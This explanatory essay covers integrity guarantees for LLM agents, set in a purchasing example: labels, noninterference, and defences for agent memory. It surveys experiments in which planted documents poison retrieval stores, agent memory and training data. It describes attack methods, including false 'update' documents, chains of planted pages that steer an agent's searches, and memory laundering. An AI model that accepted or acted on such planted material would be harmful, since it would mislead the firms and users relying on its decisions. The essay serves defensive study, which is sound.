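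A model's context gets the join of the labels on everything in it, which is Biba's minimum in another notation. One outside email among 99 trusted passages therefore makes the whole context untrusted. The rule has to be this strict because the software can't normally tell which passages the model relied on. Whatever the model then writes or requests inherits the context's label. Before the software runs a consequential action, such as sending an email or editing a file, it checks that the request and all its arguments carry the label T (trusted). The check happens outside the model, so nothing written in a bid can make the software skip it.

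A finer label lists everybody who could have written the data, and the join of several such labels is the union of their lists. A memo that draws on the policy, the scorecard and Birch's bid would carry the label {manager, clerks, Birch}, which gives a buyer more information than "untrusted".

The ideal behind the labels is noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. For integrity, it means that untrusted data has no effect at all on trusted data:

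$$d_1 =_T d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_T P(d_2)$$

In this formula, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two versions of the firm's files, and $=_T$ means that two versions agree on every trusted file, though their untrusted files may differ. $P$ is the system, here the assistant carrying out one fixed request, and $P(d)$ is the state of the files when it has finished. The arrow means "implies". If the assistant satisfies the formula, the scorecard and every other trusted file end up the same whether Birch's bid is honest or full of tricks.

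Even if the assistant copies nothing from the bid, noninterference forbids the bid from affecting whether the assistant updates the scorecard at all. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents. Working on the secrecy side, they prove that label tracking can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which blocks direct flows of data but lets an observer learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls. The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, which is often untrue of commercial models.

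### The purchasing assistant under the rules

Suppose the firm labels the policy, the scorecard and the buyer's requests as trusted, and bids and outside email as untrusted. Under the low-water-mark rule, the assistant's context becomes untrusted once it includes a bid or an outside email.

| Step | Label of the new material | Context afterwards | May the assistant change the scorecard? |
|---|---|---|---|
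| The buyer asks for a ranking | T | T | Yes |
| The assistant reads the policy | T | T | Yes |
| The assistant reads the scorecard | T | T | Yes |
| The assistant reads Birch's bid | U | U | No |
| The buyer asks for a correction to Cedar's quality score | T | U | No |

A hidden instruction in Birch's bid to raise Birch's delivery score fails even if the model obeys it, because the software refuses the edit. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the software also refuses a legitimate request from the buyer, because it can't tell whether the model's proposed edit comes from the buyer or from the bid. The same request would have succeeded before the assistant opened the bid, and it will succeed in a new conversation.

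Less conveniently, the finished memo is untrusted, and so is anything a later assistant writes after reading it. The software also blocks sending the award because that is a consequential action, although sending awards is part of the assistant's job.

Untrusted labels spread quickly. Suppose a store holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 are untrusted, and each answer draws on ten passages from documents picked at random. The chance that all ten are trusted is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the firm saves 300 memos written this way, and labels a memo untrusted when any of its passages is, about 195 will be untrusted, and the untrusted share of the store will rise from 10% to about 23%. The chance of a fully trusted answer is then about 8%. Real searches don't pick documents at random. A search about a tender will nearly always return a bid, so a purchasing department would get fewer fully trusted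 answers than this, and a department that receives few outside documents would get more.

This drawback can be partly avoided. If the buyer wants the three bids forwarded to the engineers, the software can store each bid under a name and show the model only the names. The model requests "send bid 1 to the engineers", the software fills in the text, and the model's context stays trusted. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of actions solves it whatever the files contain. Forwarding the bids is data independent, but ranking them is not, because the ranking should depend on their contents. If the ranking must count as trusted, noninterference forbids the bids from influencing it, even though the firm wants them to.

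### Endorsement

Endorsement is a deliberate exception to the usual integrity rules, an authorised decision to treat some untrusted information as trusted. Clark and Wilson's procedure for converting outside data into a valid record is an early form. Any endorsement scheme has to specify who may endorse, exactly what they endorse and for which use.

Costa and colleagues limit how much the bid can influence what the system does. A separate model without any tools reads the bid and may answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain an attacker's order to forward the mailbox, so the firm's policy can allow the answer to be used in a consequential action. Free text has no such limit and stays untrusted.

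The number of bits in an answer measures how much room it has for smuggled instructions, not how much harm a wrong answer can do. A choice among three suppliers contains only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits. Birch needs only one bit to lie about whether it delivers 95% of its orders on time. Narrow answers therefore protect the mailbox much better than they protect the choice of supplier.

A person can also endorse data. When the buyer looks at the price in Birch's bid and confirms it, the software treats that figure as trusted, so the formal guarantee depends on how carefully the buyer checked it.

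### Instruction, data-flow and judgment integrity

Labels control actions, and a biased ranking may not involve any forbidden action. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate the ways in which an attacker can come between a user's intention and what the agent does. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, and an agent should likewise carry out what its user meant. They set four conditions:

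- Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A user may delegate, for example by telling the agent to follow a particular recipe.
- Data-flow integrity requires data to go only where its origin permits. The assistant may not put Alder's price into an email to Birch, so this condition mostly protects secrets, despite its name.
- Judgment integrity requires the agent's conclusions to be unaffected by manipulative material that has no bearing on the question.
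- Tool integrity requires each add-on program to do only what it declares. An image generator that quietly copies passwords violates it.

They state judgment integrity as a formula:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

An agent receives a user's request $q$, reads untrusted data $d$, and makes a decision $J(q, d)$, such as a ranking. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the data, producing $d \oplus \delta$, then $J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$ must hold whenever the addition is irrelevant to the task. For example, if Birch, one of the valve makers being ranked, writes that leading engineers regard it as the best in the country, the ranking should stay the same, but it may change if Birch lowers its price. The condition is in effect noninterference with an exception for relevant evidence.

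It is hard to decide what is irrelevant. Qu and colleagues count an addition as irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. A benchmark can include that answer in advance, but a firm about to award a contract doesn't have it. False claims are especially hard to classify. Suppose the policy took delivery performance from the bids, and Birch exaggerated its record. The exaggeration doesn't change Birch's actual deliveries, but a careful reader with only the bids would have to score Birch higher. The definition doesn't seem to settle whether such a claim is irrelevant.

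Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. At every step an agent reasons, prepares an action or executes one, and their argument matches each way of corrupting these operations to a condition that excludes it. This argument by cases is written in ordinary prose and has not been machine-checked. It covers only attacks, not errors such as a model misreading an honest bid.

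Instruction integrity is achievable if the agent plans from the user's request alone, as in Costa and colleagues' FIDES and a related system, CaMeL. The agent then struggles with tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds. Label tracking can enforce data-flow integrity, but somebody has to write a policy for each tool. Confining add-on programs partly secures tool integrity. For judgment integrity, Qu and colleagues find that no current technique gives a guarantee, because the agent has to read the bid to judge it. They defend judgment integrity as a target, much as formal verification defines correctness for programs that are still too large to verify. That seems fair, but the target is of little use to a purchasing department, which would already have to know the right ranking to apply it.

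### Guarantees for agent memory

Labels help only if they stay attached to the information, and agent memory makes that difficult. Suppose an email tells the purchasing department that Birch has a new bank account, and the agent saves the number in a note written in its own words. A month later, the note looks like the agent's own record rather than a claim from an email. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes two other routes to the same result. A trusted tool can repeat outside content, and an attacker can plant several items that appear to confirm one another.

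Louck's remedy makes a note's authority depend on its origin. A monitor outside the model records the channel through which each item entered memory. Rewriting an item doesn't change its status, and anything derived from untrusted material is also untrusted. When the agent later tries to pay Birch, the monitor checks where the account number came from. If the source is untrusted, either two independent trusted sources, such as the supplier register and the bank, must confirm the number, or the user must give a fresh authorisation. That authorisation works once, for one tool, one account and one amount. Ten emails that repeat the number do not count as confirmation. Two sources are independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and no common source of data, so a register that copies its numbers from the bank would not count as a second source.

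Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, keep untrusted memory out of the main model's sight. A separate reader without tools searches the memory, and the main model receives only opaque references to what it finds. When the agent needs an actual value, a gate displays that value with its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a checking model accepts or rejects it. The central theorem is a relaxed form of noninterference:

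$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Beh_P(\rho_1) = Beh_P(\rho_2)$$

The agent runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ have the same initial visible state, user input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted memories may differ in any way. $DT$ is the display transcript, which contains everything the gate showed and every decision made there. $Beh_P$ is the behaviour of the protected main model, meaning its operations, tool calls and replies. If both runs produce the same transcript, the protected model behaves the same way in both, so untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what someone had the opportunity to see.

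| | Louck | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No untrusted item triggers a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh user authorisation | Sensitive tools receive only values that the user typed or endorsed for that tool, and hidden memory has no other influence |
| Machine check | Exhaustive search of all 3,270 reachable states, with three memory slots and at most two sessions | Proofs in Lean 4, a program that checks each logical step, for a single user and runs of any length |
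| Main assumptions | The monitor records origins correctly, and the attacker controls neither the user's authorisations nor two independent sources | Labels follow the true source, stored items cannot change, and the gate displays them faithfully |
| Outside the guarantee | Biased answers that lead to no consequential action | Whether an endorsed value is true |

Louck also obtained two negative results by machine. If the monitor relies on a note's wording or recorded ancestry, the search finds a sequence that breaks the system, in which an untrusted item is written, paraphrased and then acted on. The guarantee also fails if the monitor doesn't record an item's origin when the item enters memory. One failing sequence is enough to show that a design is unsafe, so the model's small size hardly weakens these results. The size matters more for the positive result, because a system that is safe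 with three notes could in principle fail with four. To narrow this gap, Louck checked by machine that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, then argued by hand that the steps don't depend on the number of notes or sessions. A full machine proof for any size remains to be done.

The proof by Jiang and colleagues covers runs of any length, but the Lean files are available only on request until the paper is published. The approval it models is also broader than Louck's. Once the buyer has endorsed an account number for the payment tool, the agent may reuse that number with that tool in other tasks and for other purposes. This saves the buyer repeated questions, but a single mistaken approval also carries over to later payments.

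The assumption most likely to fail in an office is that sources and reviewers are independent. In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while an attacker who controlled two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they extended their gate to shared memory, where an item becomes available to everyone without further checks once enough different users confirm it. Under assumed rates of reviewer accuracy, they calculate that a poisoned item has less than a 1% chance of getting through per attempt. Past a certain point, improving reviewers' accuracy lowers the risk much more than adding reviewers does. Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes, such as two buyers who both rely on the supplier scorecard, raise the risk.

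For the valve contract, the gap between actions and answers matters most. The assistant's memo is an answer, whereas Louck's system guards what the agent does with a stored value, such as an address or an account number. Checks with the register and the bank can each confirm Birch's account, but not that Birch should have won the contract.

### Authorised but wrong

The clerk's mistyped delivery score passes the label check. The policy and the scorecard are both trusted, and T ⊔ T = T, so the result is trusted and Birch wins. Louck's monitor would not require a second source, because no untrusted item is involved. Jiang and colleagues are stricter and treat anything the agent reads from a file as untrusted until somebody endorses it. But their gate would show the buyer the number 76 and the scorecard as its source, and both would look right. They write that trust in their system denotes provenance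 and authorisation, "not factual correctness". Biba's MITRE report similarly defines integrity as a system's adherence to a set code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code.

An outdated policy causes the same problem, since it has the same integrity label as the current one. A firm can reduce this risk by giving each policy an expiry date or marking old versions as superseded, and software can check either as easily as a label. But someone has to mark the old version when the policy changes, and if they forget, it will appear to be still in force.

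Endorsement can make matters worse. If a buyer accepts Birch's false claim of 95% on-time delivery, the claim becomes trusted, and later assistants will use it without a warning.

Of these models, Clark and Wilson's comes closest to dealing with false records, because it compares them with something outside the file. They saw separation of duties partly as a way to keep records in line with the real things they describe, since a computer can't normally check what is in the warehouse. The people who check still have to report what they see, and their reports may be labelled untrusted. If an outside haulier correctly emails the purchasing department that Birch's last two consignments arrived late, the email is labelled untrusted, while the false 76 in the scorecard is labelled trusted. An assistant that follows the labels has to leave the 76 in place until somebody with the authority to change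 it reads the email.

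## Experiments with planted false documents

An assistant that keeps no integrity labels treats the haulier's honest email and a forged one alike, as passages that match the question. Researchers have measured how often a forged document changes the answer. In most of their experiments, they add false texts to a store, ask questions, and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of questions for which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

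A planted document has to meet two conditions. The search must return it, and the model must then believe it, which here means only that the model gives the document's claim as its answer. Roughly,

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{found})$$

Suppose someone plants a file in the purchasing firm's store which claims that Alder has stopped making valves. If the search returns the file for 95% of questions about Alder, and the model repeats the claim in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 76% of the questions (0.95 × 0.8). The formula leaves out cases in which the model gives the attacker's answer without having seen the file, which should be rare when the answer is arbitrary.

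### Five texts per question

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set the pattern for later work. Their attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, and adds five short texts for that question to the store. The attacker cannot read the store or query the model that will answer. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knows nothing about the search component. For $M$ chosen questions, the attacker tries to maximise

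$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(LLM(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

Here $D$ is the original store and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts. The search returns the passages $\mathcal{E}$ for question $Q_i$, and $R_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

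Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, so the search will return it, and another that supports the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually about 30 words long, in one to three attempts on average.

Zou and colleagues tested eight answering models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of LLaMA-2, on 100 questions from each of three public collections, which contained 2.7 to 8.8 million passages each. The search returned five passages for each question. In the harder version, the attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the collection and the model. Without planted texts, the system in its default setting answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

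Simpler attacks, which met only one of the two conditions, did worse on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. A planted text that only repeated the question always came back from the search but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. False passages without the question made up about half of the search results and succeeded in 69% of cases. The full attack succeeded in 97%. On another collection, HotpotQA, the false passages alone did as well as the full attack.

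The headline success rates are weaker evidence about what models believe than they seem. With five planted texts per question and five search results, planted texts made up between 89% and 100% of what the model read. The model rarely had a true document to weigh against the false ones, so it is not very surprising that it repeated them. When Zou and colleagues had the search return 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell sharply to 41%, which is still high for a claim that about nine in ten of the passages did not support.

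The attack also changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, and the search returned a planted text for 0.3% of those questions. A firm that tests its assistant on a sample of ordinary questions would therefore probably not notice the attack.

### One text and a false update

Planting five texts for every question is laborious and conspicuous. For example, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for the same influential words in several retrieved documents, so it has little to compare when only one is false. Later attackers therefore tried to use a single text.

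Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five retrieved passages were relevant, so five planted texts would outnumber the relevant ones. With only one planted text per question, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded in 52% to 83% of cases on four GPT models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o.

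The CorruptRAG attack had a success rate of 84% to 98% with one planted text. The text describes the correct answer as out of date and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which is easy if they can put the question to the system beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose to try to affect related questions too. That version did about equally well on the original questions.

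CorruptRAG also remained more effective when the defenders added correct material to what the model read. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct material seems to work much less well against a planted document that explains why the others disagree with it than against one that simply contradicts them.

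In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single planted document, a story of about 200 words. It states the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. The document contains no instructions to the model. CorruptRAG had already used a false update, but without the invented events or the list of institutions.

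ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, against 28% to 77% for the two versions of CorruptRAG and 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG, each with one text. Lu and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of these figures:

- The stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, the system searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the store was false.
- The four answering models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
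- Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, and different attacks may have faced different questions.
- One language model wrote the planted documents and also judged whether they had worked.

ToxicRAG's lead over its best rival, between 0 and 11 percentage points, is uncertain. In a separate comparison of search components, it scored 71% on Natural Questions, apparently with the same settings that gave 88% in the main test. This 17-point gap is larger than any of its leads.

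One result from *ToxicRAG* is still useful because it separates how often the search returns a planted document from how often that document then misleads the model. On MS-MARCO, the largest of its three stores, with about 9,100 genuine passages, the search returned a planted document for 66% of the questions, and 61% to 63% of the attacks succeeded. If an attack can succeed only when the search returns its document, the attacks succeeded in at least 0.61 / 0.66, or 92%, of the cases in which the models received the document. The search returned PoisonedRAG's texts more often, for 88% of the questions, but those attacks succeeded in only 34% to 43% of cases, so ToxicRAG's elaborate stories were harder to find but more convincing.

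### Large stores and inconspicuous texts

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured both factors on a more realistic scale, with one planted document per question and 361,000 passages in the store. The attack changes some words in a genuine passage on the topic so that it will still rank highly after the attacker adds a sentence containing the false claim. On Natural Questions, the planted document was among the top five results for 76.8% of the questions, and the attack succeeded for 57.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a belief rate of about 75%.

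The 57.5% rate may be too high, because the judging model still counted 21.3% of the answers as successes when Qian planted the altered passage without any false claim. Some of the 57.5% may therefore be answers that would have been wrong anyway, or mistakes by the judge. Results in this literature also depend a good deal on the scoring method. In Qian's rerun of PoisonedRAG, 64.3% of the answers contained the attacker's answer as a string, but a judging model classified only 48.2% as endorsing it.

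Larger stores gave some protection. As the store grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions for which the planted document ranked in the top ten results fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The success rate fell more, probably because better genuine passages also reached the model and contradicted the false one. Few firms have 21 million passages on any subject, so a company's store is likely to be at the vulnerable end of this range.

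Qian also asked ten people with experience in language research to rate 600 documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 83% of the near-gibberish texts that an older method produces, 57% of PoisonedRAG's texts, 14.7% of Qian's and 7.3% of the genuine passages. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between 14.7% and 7.3% could be chance, or careful readers may have noticed something in Qian's texts.

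The attacker needs access to the internals of the search component to choose the altered words. When Qian used documents tuned to one search component against five others, average success dropped to 39%. Qian also tested only old answering models, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and no stronger ones.

### Which document a model believes

These experiments also give some evidence about how models choose between documents that disagree. PoisonedRAG's success rose with the share of planted texts among the results. But models often followed a single planted text over several genuine ones, particularly if it included a claim to be newer.

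Position in the search results seems to matter less. In the *ToxicRAG* tests on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG method placed a planted text first for 90% of the questions but succeeded in 30% to 46% of cases. ToxicRAG placed one first for only 47% of the questions but succeeded in 86% to 91% of cases. Lu and colleagues warn that this is only an association, and their search measure counts any planted document, including one written for a different question.

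The effect of named authorities is unclear. ToxicRAG's documents cite 15 institutions by default, but varying the requested number from 5 to 25 made little difference. Lu and colleagues did not test the story with no authorities cited, so either a few are enough or the invented reasons account for most of the documents' effect.

A planted document can also fail because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Qian found that models often kept to well-established facts, such as the speed of light, whatever the planted document claimed, and this accounted for about 18% of the attack's failures. Training doesn't protect a firm's internal facts in this way. The model learned nothing in training about Birch's delivery record, so it can only compare one document with another.

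Preferring the newer document is often the right choice. An assistant that ignored a note saying "this replaces the earlier policy" would rank the suppliers by last year's weights. A false update imitates this kind of note, and even a model that reads well can't tell from the wording which note is genuine. The firm therefore has to rely on labels or other records of who saved the file.

### Systems that search in several steps

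Newer assistants often search several times, reading the results and deciding what to look for next, which gives them a chance to recover from a false document. In an example from *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a planted claim, noted that the information was conflicting, and searched again for the original subject.

Choi and colleagues designed KidnapRAG, an attack that exploits an agent's repeated searches. The attacker plants several documents. The entry document matches a search the agent is likely to make, states that the question rests on a mistake, and suggests a new search for an invented name. No genuine document contains that name, so the next search returns only planted ones. Further documents keep the agent on this path, and the last one instructs it to give the attacker's answer. KidnapRAG is therefore partly indirect prompt injection, unlike ToxicRAG,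 whose planted documents contain only false statements.

KidnapRAG was tested on two agent frameworks, each with two models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, using three collections of questions that require several facts to answer. It succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases, and PoisonedRAG in 0% to 10%. All the documents were necessary to the method. With one model, QwQ-32B, success on HotpotQA was 19% without any linking documents, 51% with three and 31% with four.

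An attack can also make a model answer wrongly without controlling what it says. When Choi and colleagues removed the final instruction, the attacker's answer never appeared, but one model's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68% to 24%. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants a rival's bid to be handled badly.

Several researchers have now tested the PoisonedRAG method under different conditions:

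| Tested by | Planted texts | Answering models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five per question | Eight models, including GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One per question | Four GPT models | 52–83% |
| Qian | One per question | Llama-2-7B | 45–48% |
| Lu and colleagues | One per question | Four small models | 22–46% |
| Choi and colleagues | Five per search | Four models that search in steps | 0–10% |

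The bottom row overstates how safe repeated searching is. Choi and colleagues used the same harmful sentence as the attacker's answer to every question, and a model has more reason to reject that than a plausible wrong name. Zou and colleagues had tested their attack on a simpler searching agent with plausible wrong answers, and it succeeded in 52% to 72% of cases. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the answers.

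KidnapRAG works best when the attacker can watch the system's searches, which some public services display. When the attacker could not see the searches, it succeeded in 23% to 38% of cases on one of the frameworks. Choi and colleagues assume that the search engine will index the planted pages, but on the open web such pages compete with established sources and may take time to appear. They did not test agents with a separate planning or checking component.

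### Agent memory

Attacking an agent's memory requires less access than attacking a document store, because the agent writes to its own memory. The attacker only has to get the agent to save a note from an email or a web page, which is the laundering that Louck's monitor is designed to prevent.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, measured how often planted notes influence the answers of several recent models. They used MPBench, which pairs requests with web pages, emails, documents and tool results, some of which try to plant a preference, a policy or a statement about whom to trust. They stored all the cases in one user's memory and scored 2,999 attacks in which the planted note could affect the answer to a later request. An attack counted as a success if the answer endorsed or acted on the note, but not if it only reported what the source claimed.

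Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 10.9% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 26.7% with GPT-5.6-terra, 41.1% with Qwen3.8-Flash and 49.8% with the older GPT-4o-mini. Many users would not notice if an assistant treated a supplier's claim to be an "approved vendor" as company policy. The models also tended to adopt unconfirmed suggestions about the user from harmless documents, so such errors don't always require an attacker.

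These results also need caution, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and the memory held thousands of planted claims, far more than most real memories would. The attack rate in a normal memory could be lower, because fewer planted notes would match a request, or higher, because an attacker could target one user.

When users share an agent's memory, one of them can attack the others through it. In MINJA, a method that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, an ordinary user asks the agent a series of apparently normal questions, and the agent saves the faulty reasoning they lead to. Li and colleagues reran the attack on an agent that answers questions about patient records. The aim was to give a colleague who asked about one patient another patient's data. Access rights on the memory itself would not stop this, because the attacker never touches the memory directly.

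### Planted training documents

False documents can also enter a model much earlier, through its training text. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a rare trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant. This was a surprise, since many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. The experiment did not show that 250 documents can make a model state a falsehood as fact, or that the result holds for the much larger commercial models. A firm that uses a model only to search its own files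 is at greater risk from one false document among those files.

### From trivia to an organisation's decisions

An attacker needs a way to put documents where the model will read them. Lu and colleagues assume this access and do not say which real systems grant it. In the purchasing department, outsiders can submit bids and emails but cannot plant a false policy or scorecard. An employee who holds a grudge or has been bribed can save files like any other employee.

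Bids also make the attacker's task easier in a way the experiments don't capture. Most of the effort in PoisonedRAG and SilentRetrieval goes into getting the search to return the planted text. A firm that asks its assistant to rank three bids gives the model all three, so P(found) is close to 1 and only belief is uncertain.

The experiments also usually assume that the attacker knows the question. A bidder can guess its subject but not its wording, though this may be only a small obstacle. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their texts, the attack's success rate fell from 91–99% to 79–93%. A question about a different aspect of the same subject would be a harder test, since a planted claim about delivery times might never come up in a discussion of payment terms.

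The greatest difference is in what counts as a successful attack. Most of the tests score short factual answers, such as who played a part in a film. A false fact in a procurement decision, like the clerk's mistyped score, matters only if it changes the ranking. In the valve contract, Birch has 59.4 points from price and quality and needs more than 81.5 to beat Alder, so it needs a delivery score of at least 74. Its true score is 67. If the assistant accepted a false score of 72, the attack would count as a success in a trivia test, but Alder would still win the contract. If only one in four accepted falsehoods changed a decision, the 76% in the opening example would fall to 19%.

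A persuasive document can affect a decision without making a false claim that anyone could score. A bid may describe an ordinary guarantee as exceptional, or suggest that the policy's delivery criterion matters less for small valves. None of these experiments would detect that kind of influence, which is close to what Qu and colleagues mean by a failure of judgment integrity.

Zou and colleagues mention biased product recommendations and false reports of a company's bankruptcy as possible uses of their attack, but tested neither. Sutton's demonstration concerned tenders but did not measure how often a bid succeeds in manipulating the summary. The memory tests come closest to an organisation's concerns, because some of the planted notes are policies or statements about whom to trust. They are also the only ones of these experiments to include models from 2026. The evidence on false documents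 in a searched store comes mostly from models released between 2023 and 2025, many of them small. Stronger models may be better at noticing a suspicious update, but they may also be better at following a well-argued false one. The memory results suggest that models of the same generation can differ by a factor of almost four.

A more informative experiment would give a current model a realistic set of bids, a policy and a scorecard, ask it to award the contract, and repeat the task with one false claim added to a bid or an email. The result would be the share of awards that changed. The experiment would also need a baseline, since a model may change its ranking between two runs on identical files.

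## Experiments in which models damage records without an attacker

A purchasing department with honest bidders and honest staff can still end up with false records, because its assistant can introduce errors when it edits files. This unintended corruption is harder to measure than an attack, because a researcher who plants a false document knows which wrong answer to look for. An accidental error can appear anywhere in a file, so finding it requires a correct copy to compare with, and for most office work no such copy exists.

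### An edit and its inverse

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers tested for editing errors without having to write out the correct edited version of each document. They had a model transform a document, then gave the result to the same model in a fresh session with an instruction to reverse the change. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document, so the researchers could check for errors by comparing the final document with the original.

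The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and calendars to crystallography and music notation. It has 310 work environments, about six per field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, between five and ten reversible edits, and a few files on a related subject that the model doesn't need. The main experiment runs ten round trips in a row, each consisting of an edit and its reversal, for a total of 20 interactions, and takes the edits in turn. At each step, the model is given only the current files, without the history of earlier steps.

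For an accounting ledger, the researchers imagined what edits an auditor, a grant writer or a board treasurer might want. One typical edit splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and its inverse merges them back together. Splitting loses the original order of the entries, so for edits like this the researchers instructed the model to record the order in a small extra file.

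Suppose the ledger has 200 entries and comes back with 190, some of them with the wrong amount or category. For each field the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts, here the entries, and scores how much of the content survived. They then divided the loss in two. If $c$ is the share of the expected entries that are present and $s$ is the score, both between 0 and 1, then

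$$\text{missing} = 1 - c \qquad \text{altered} = c - s$$

The ledger scores 0.88 because it lost 5 points to missing entries (1 − 190/200) and 7 points to wrong ones. If two payments of the same amount have swapped categories, the total is still right, and only somebody who looks at spending by category could notice.

Asking a language model to compare the documents was a poor substitute for the 52 scoring programs, though the programs took a lot of work to write. GPT 5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, and only 0.47 when the returned document was about as long as the original. Language models tended to rate a document too highly when it looked like the original but contained serious errors.

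### Scores after ten round trips

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 19 models in the experiment, with 80.9 out of 100 after 20 interactions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. These three lost about a quarter of the content on average, compared with about half across all 19 models.

Python code was an exception, with an average loss of under 1% in the stronger models. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where software can check answers automatically, which makes training easier. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents from science and engineering scored 97.3 on average, structured records such as ledgers 91.5, and everyday documents 89.9. Losses were smaller in repetitive documents and larger in ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting it or sorting its contents into categories, were slightly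 harder than local changes. A purchasing policy is mostly prose, so success with code is weak evidence that a model would revise one safely.

Most of the damage came from a few large failures. The researchers counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lost at least 10 points, and these failures accounted for over 80% of the total loss in every model. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, as did 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. The stronger models had these failures later and less often.

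The damage from older and weaker models was mostly dropped content. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models left most of the content in place but got some of it wrong. This kind of damage is harder to spot, since a clerk is more likely to notice that a ledger has lost a third of its entries than that a complete one contains several wrong amounts.

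### Why the losses slow down

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2 after one round trip. If every round trip destroyed the same proportion of what was left, its score after ten would be

$$100 \times 0.942^{10} \approx 55$$

The measured score was 73.1. The first round trip cost 5.8% and the next nine cost only about 2.8% each.

One possible reason is that some documents are much easier to damage than others. The table shows how the average score changes if the same initial loss falls on all the documents or on only some of them.

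| How the losses are spread | After one round trip | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every document loses 5.8% each time | 94.2 | 55.0 |
| Half the documents lose 11.6% each time, the rest nothing | 94.2 | 64.6 |
| A quarter lose 23.2% each time, the rest nothing | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |

Critical failures follow the same pattern. In the first round trip, 13.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had a critical failure. If every run had faced that same risk in each round trip, about 77% would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 49.7% did.

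Repetition also slows the losses. Many environments have fewer than ten edits, so some edits repeat. When the researchers made GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times, it scored 87.1 at the end, against 66.9 when the edits varied. A firm that uses an assistant for the same monthly update might therefore see much less damage than one that gives it a different job each week. The experiments don't show how much of the slowing comes from repetition and how much from differences between documents.

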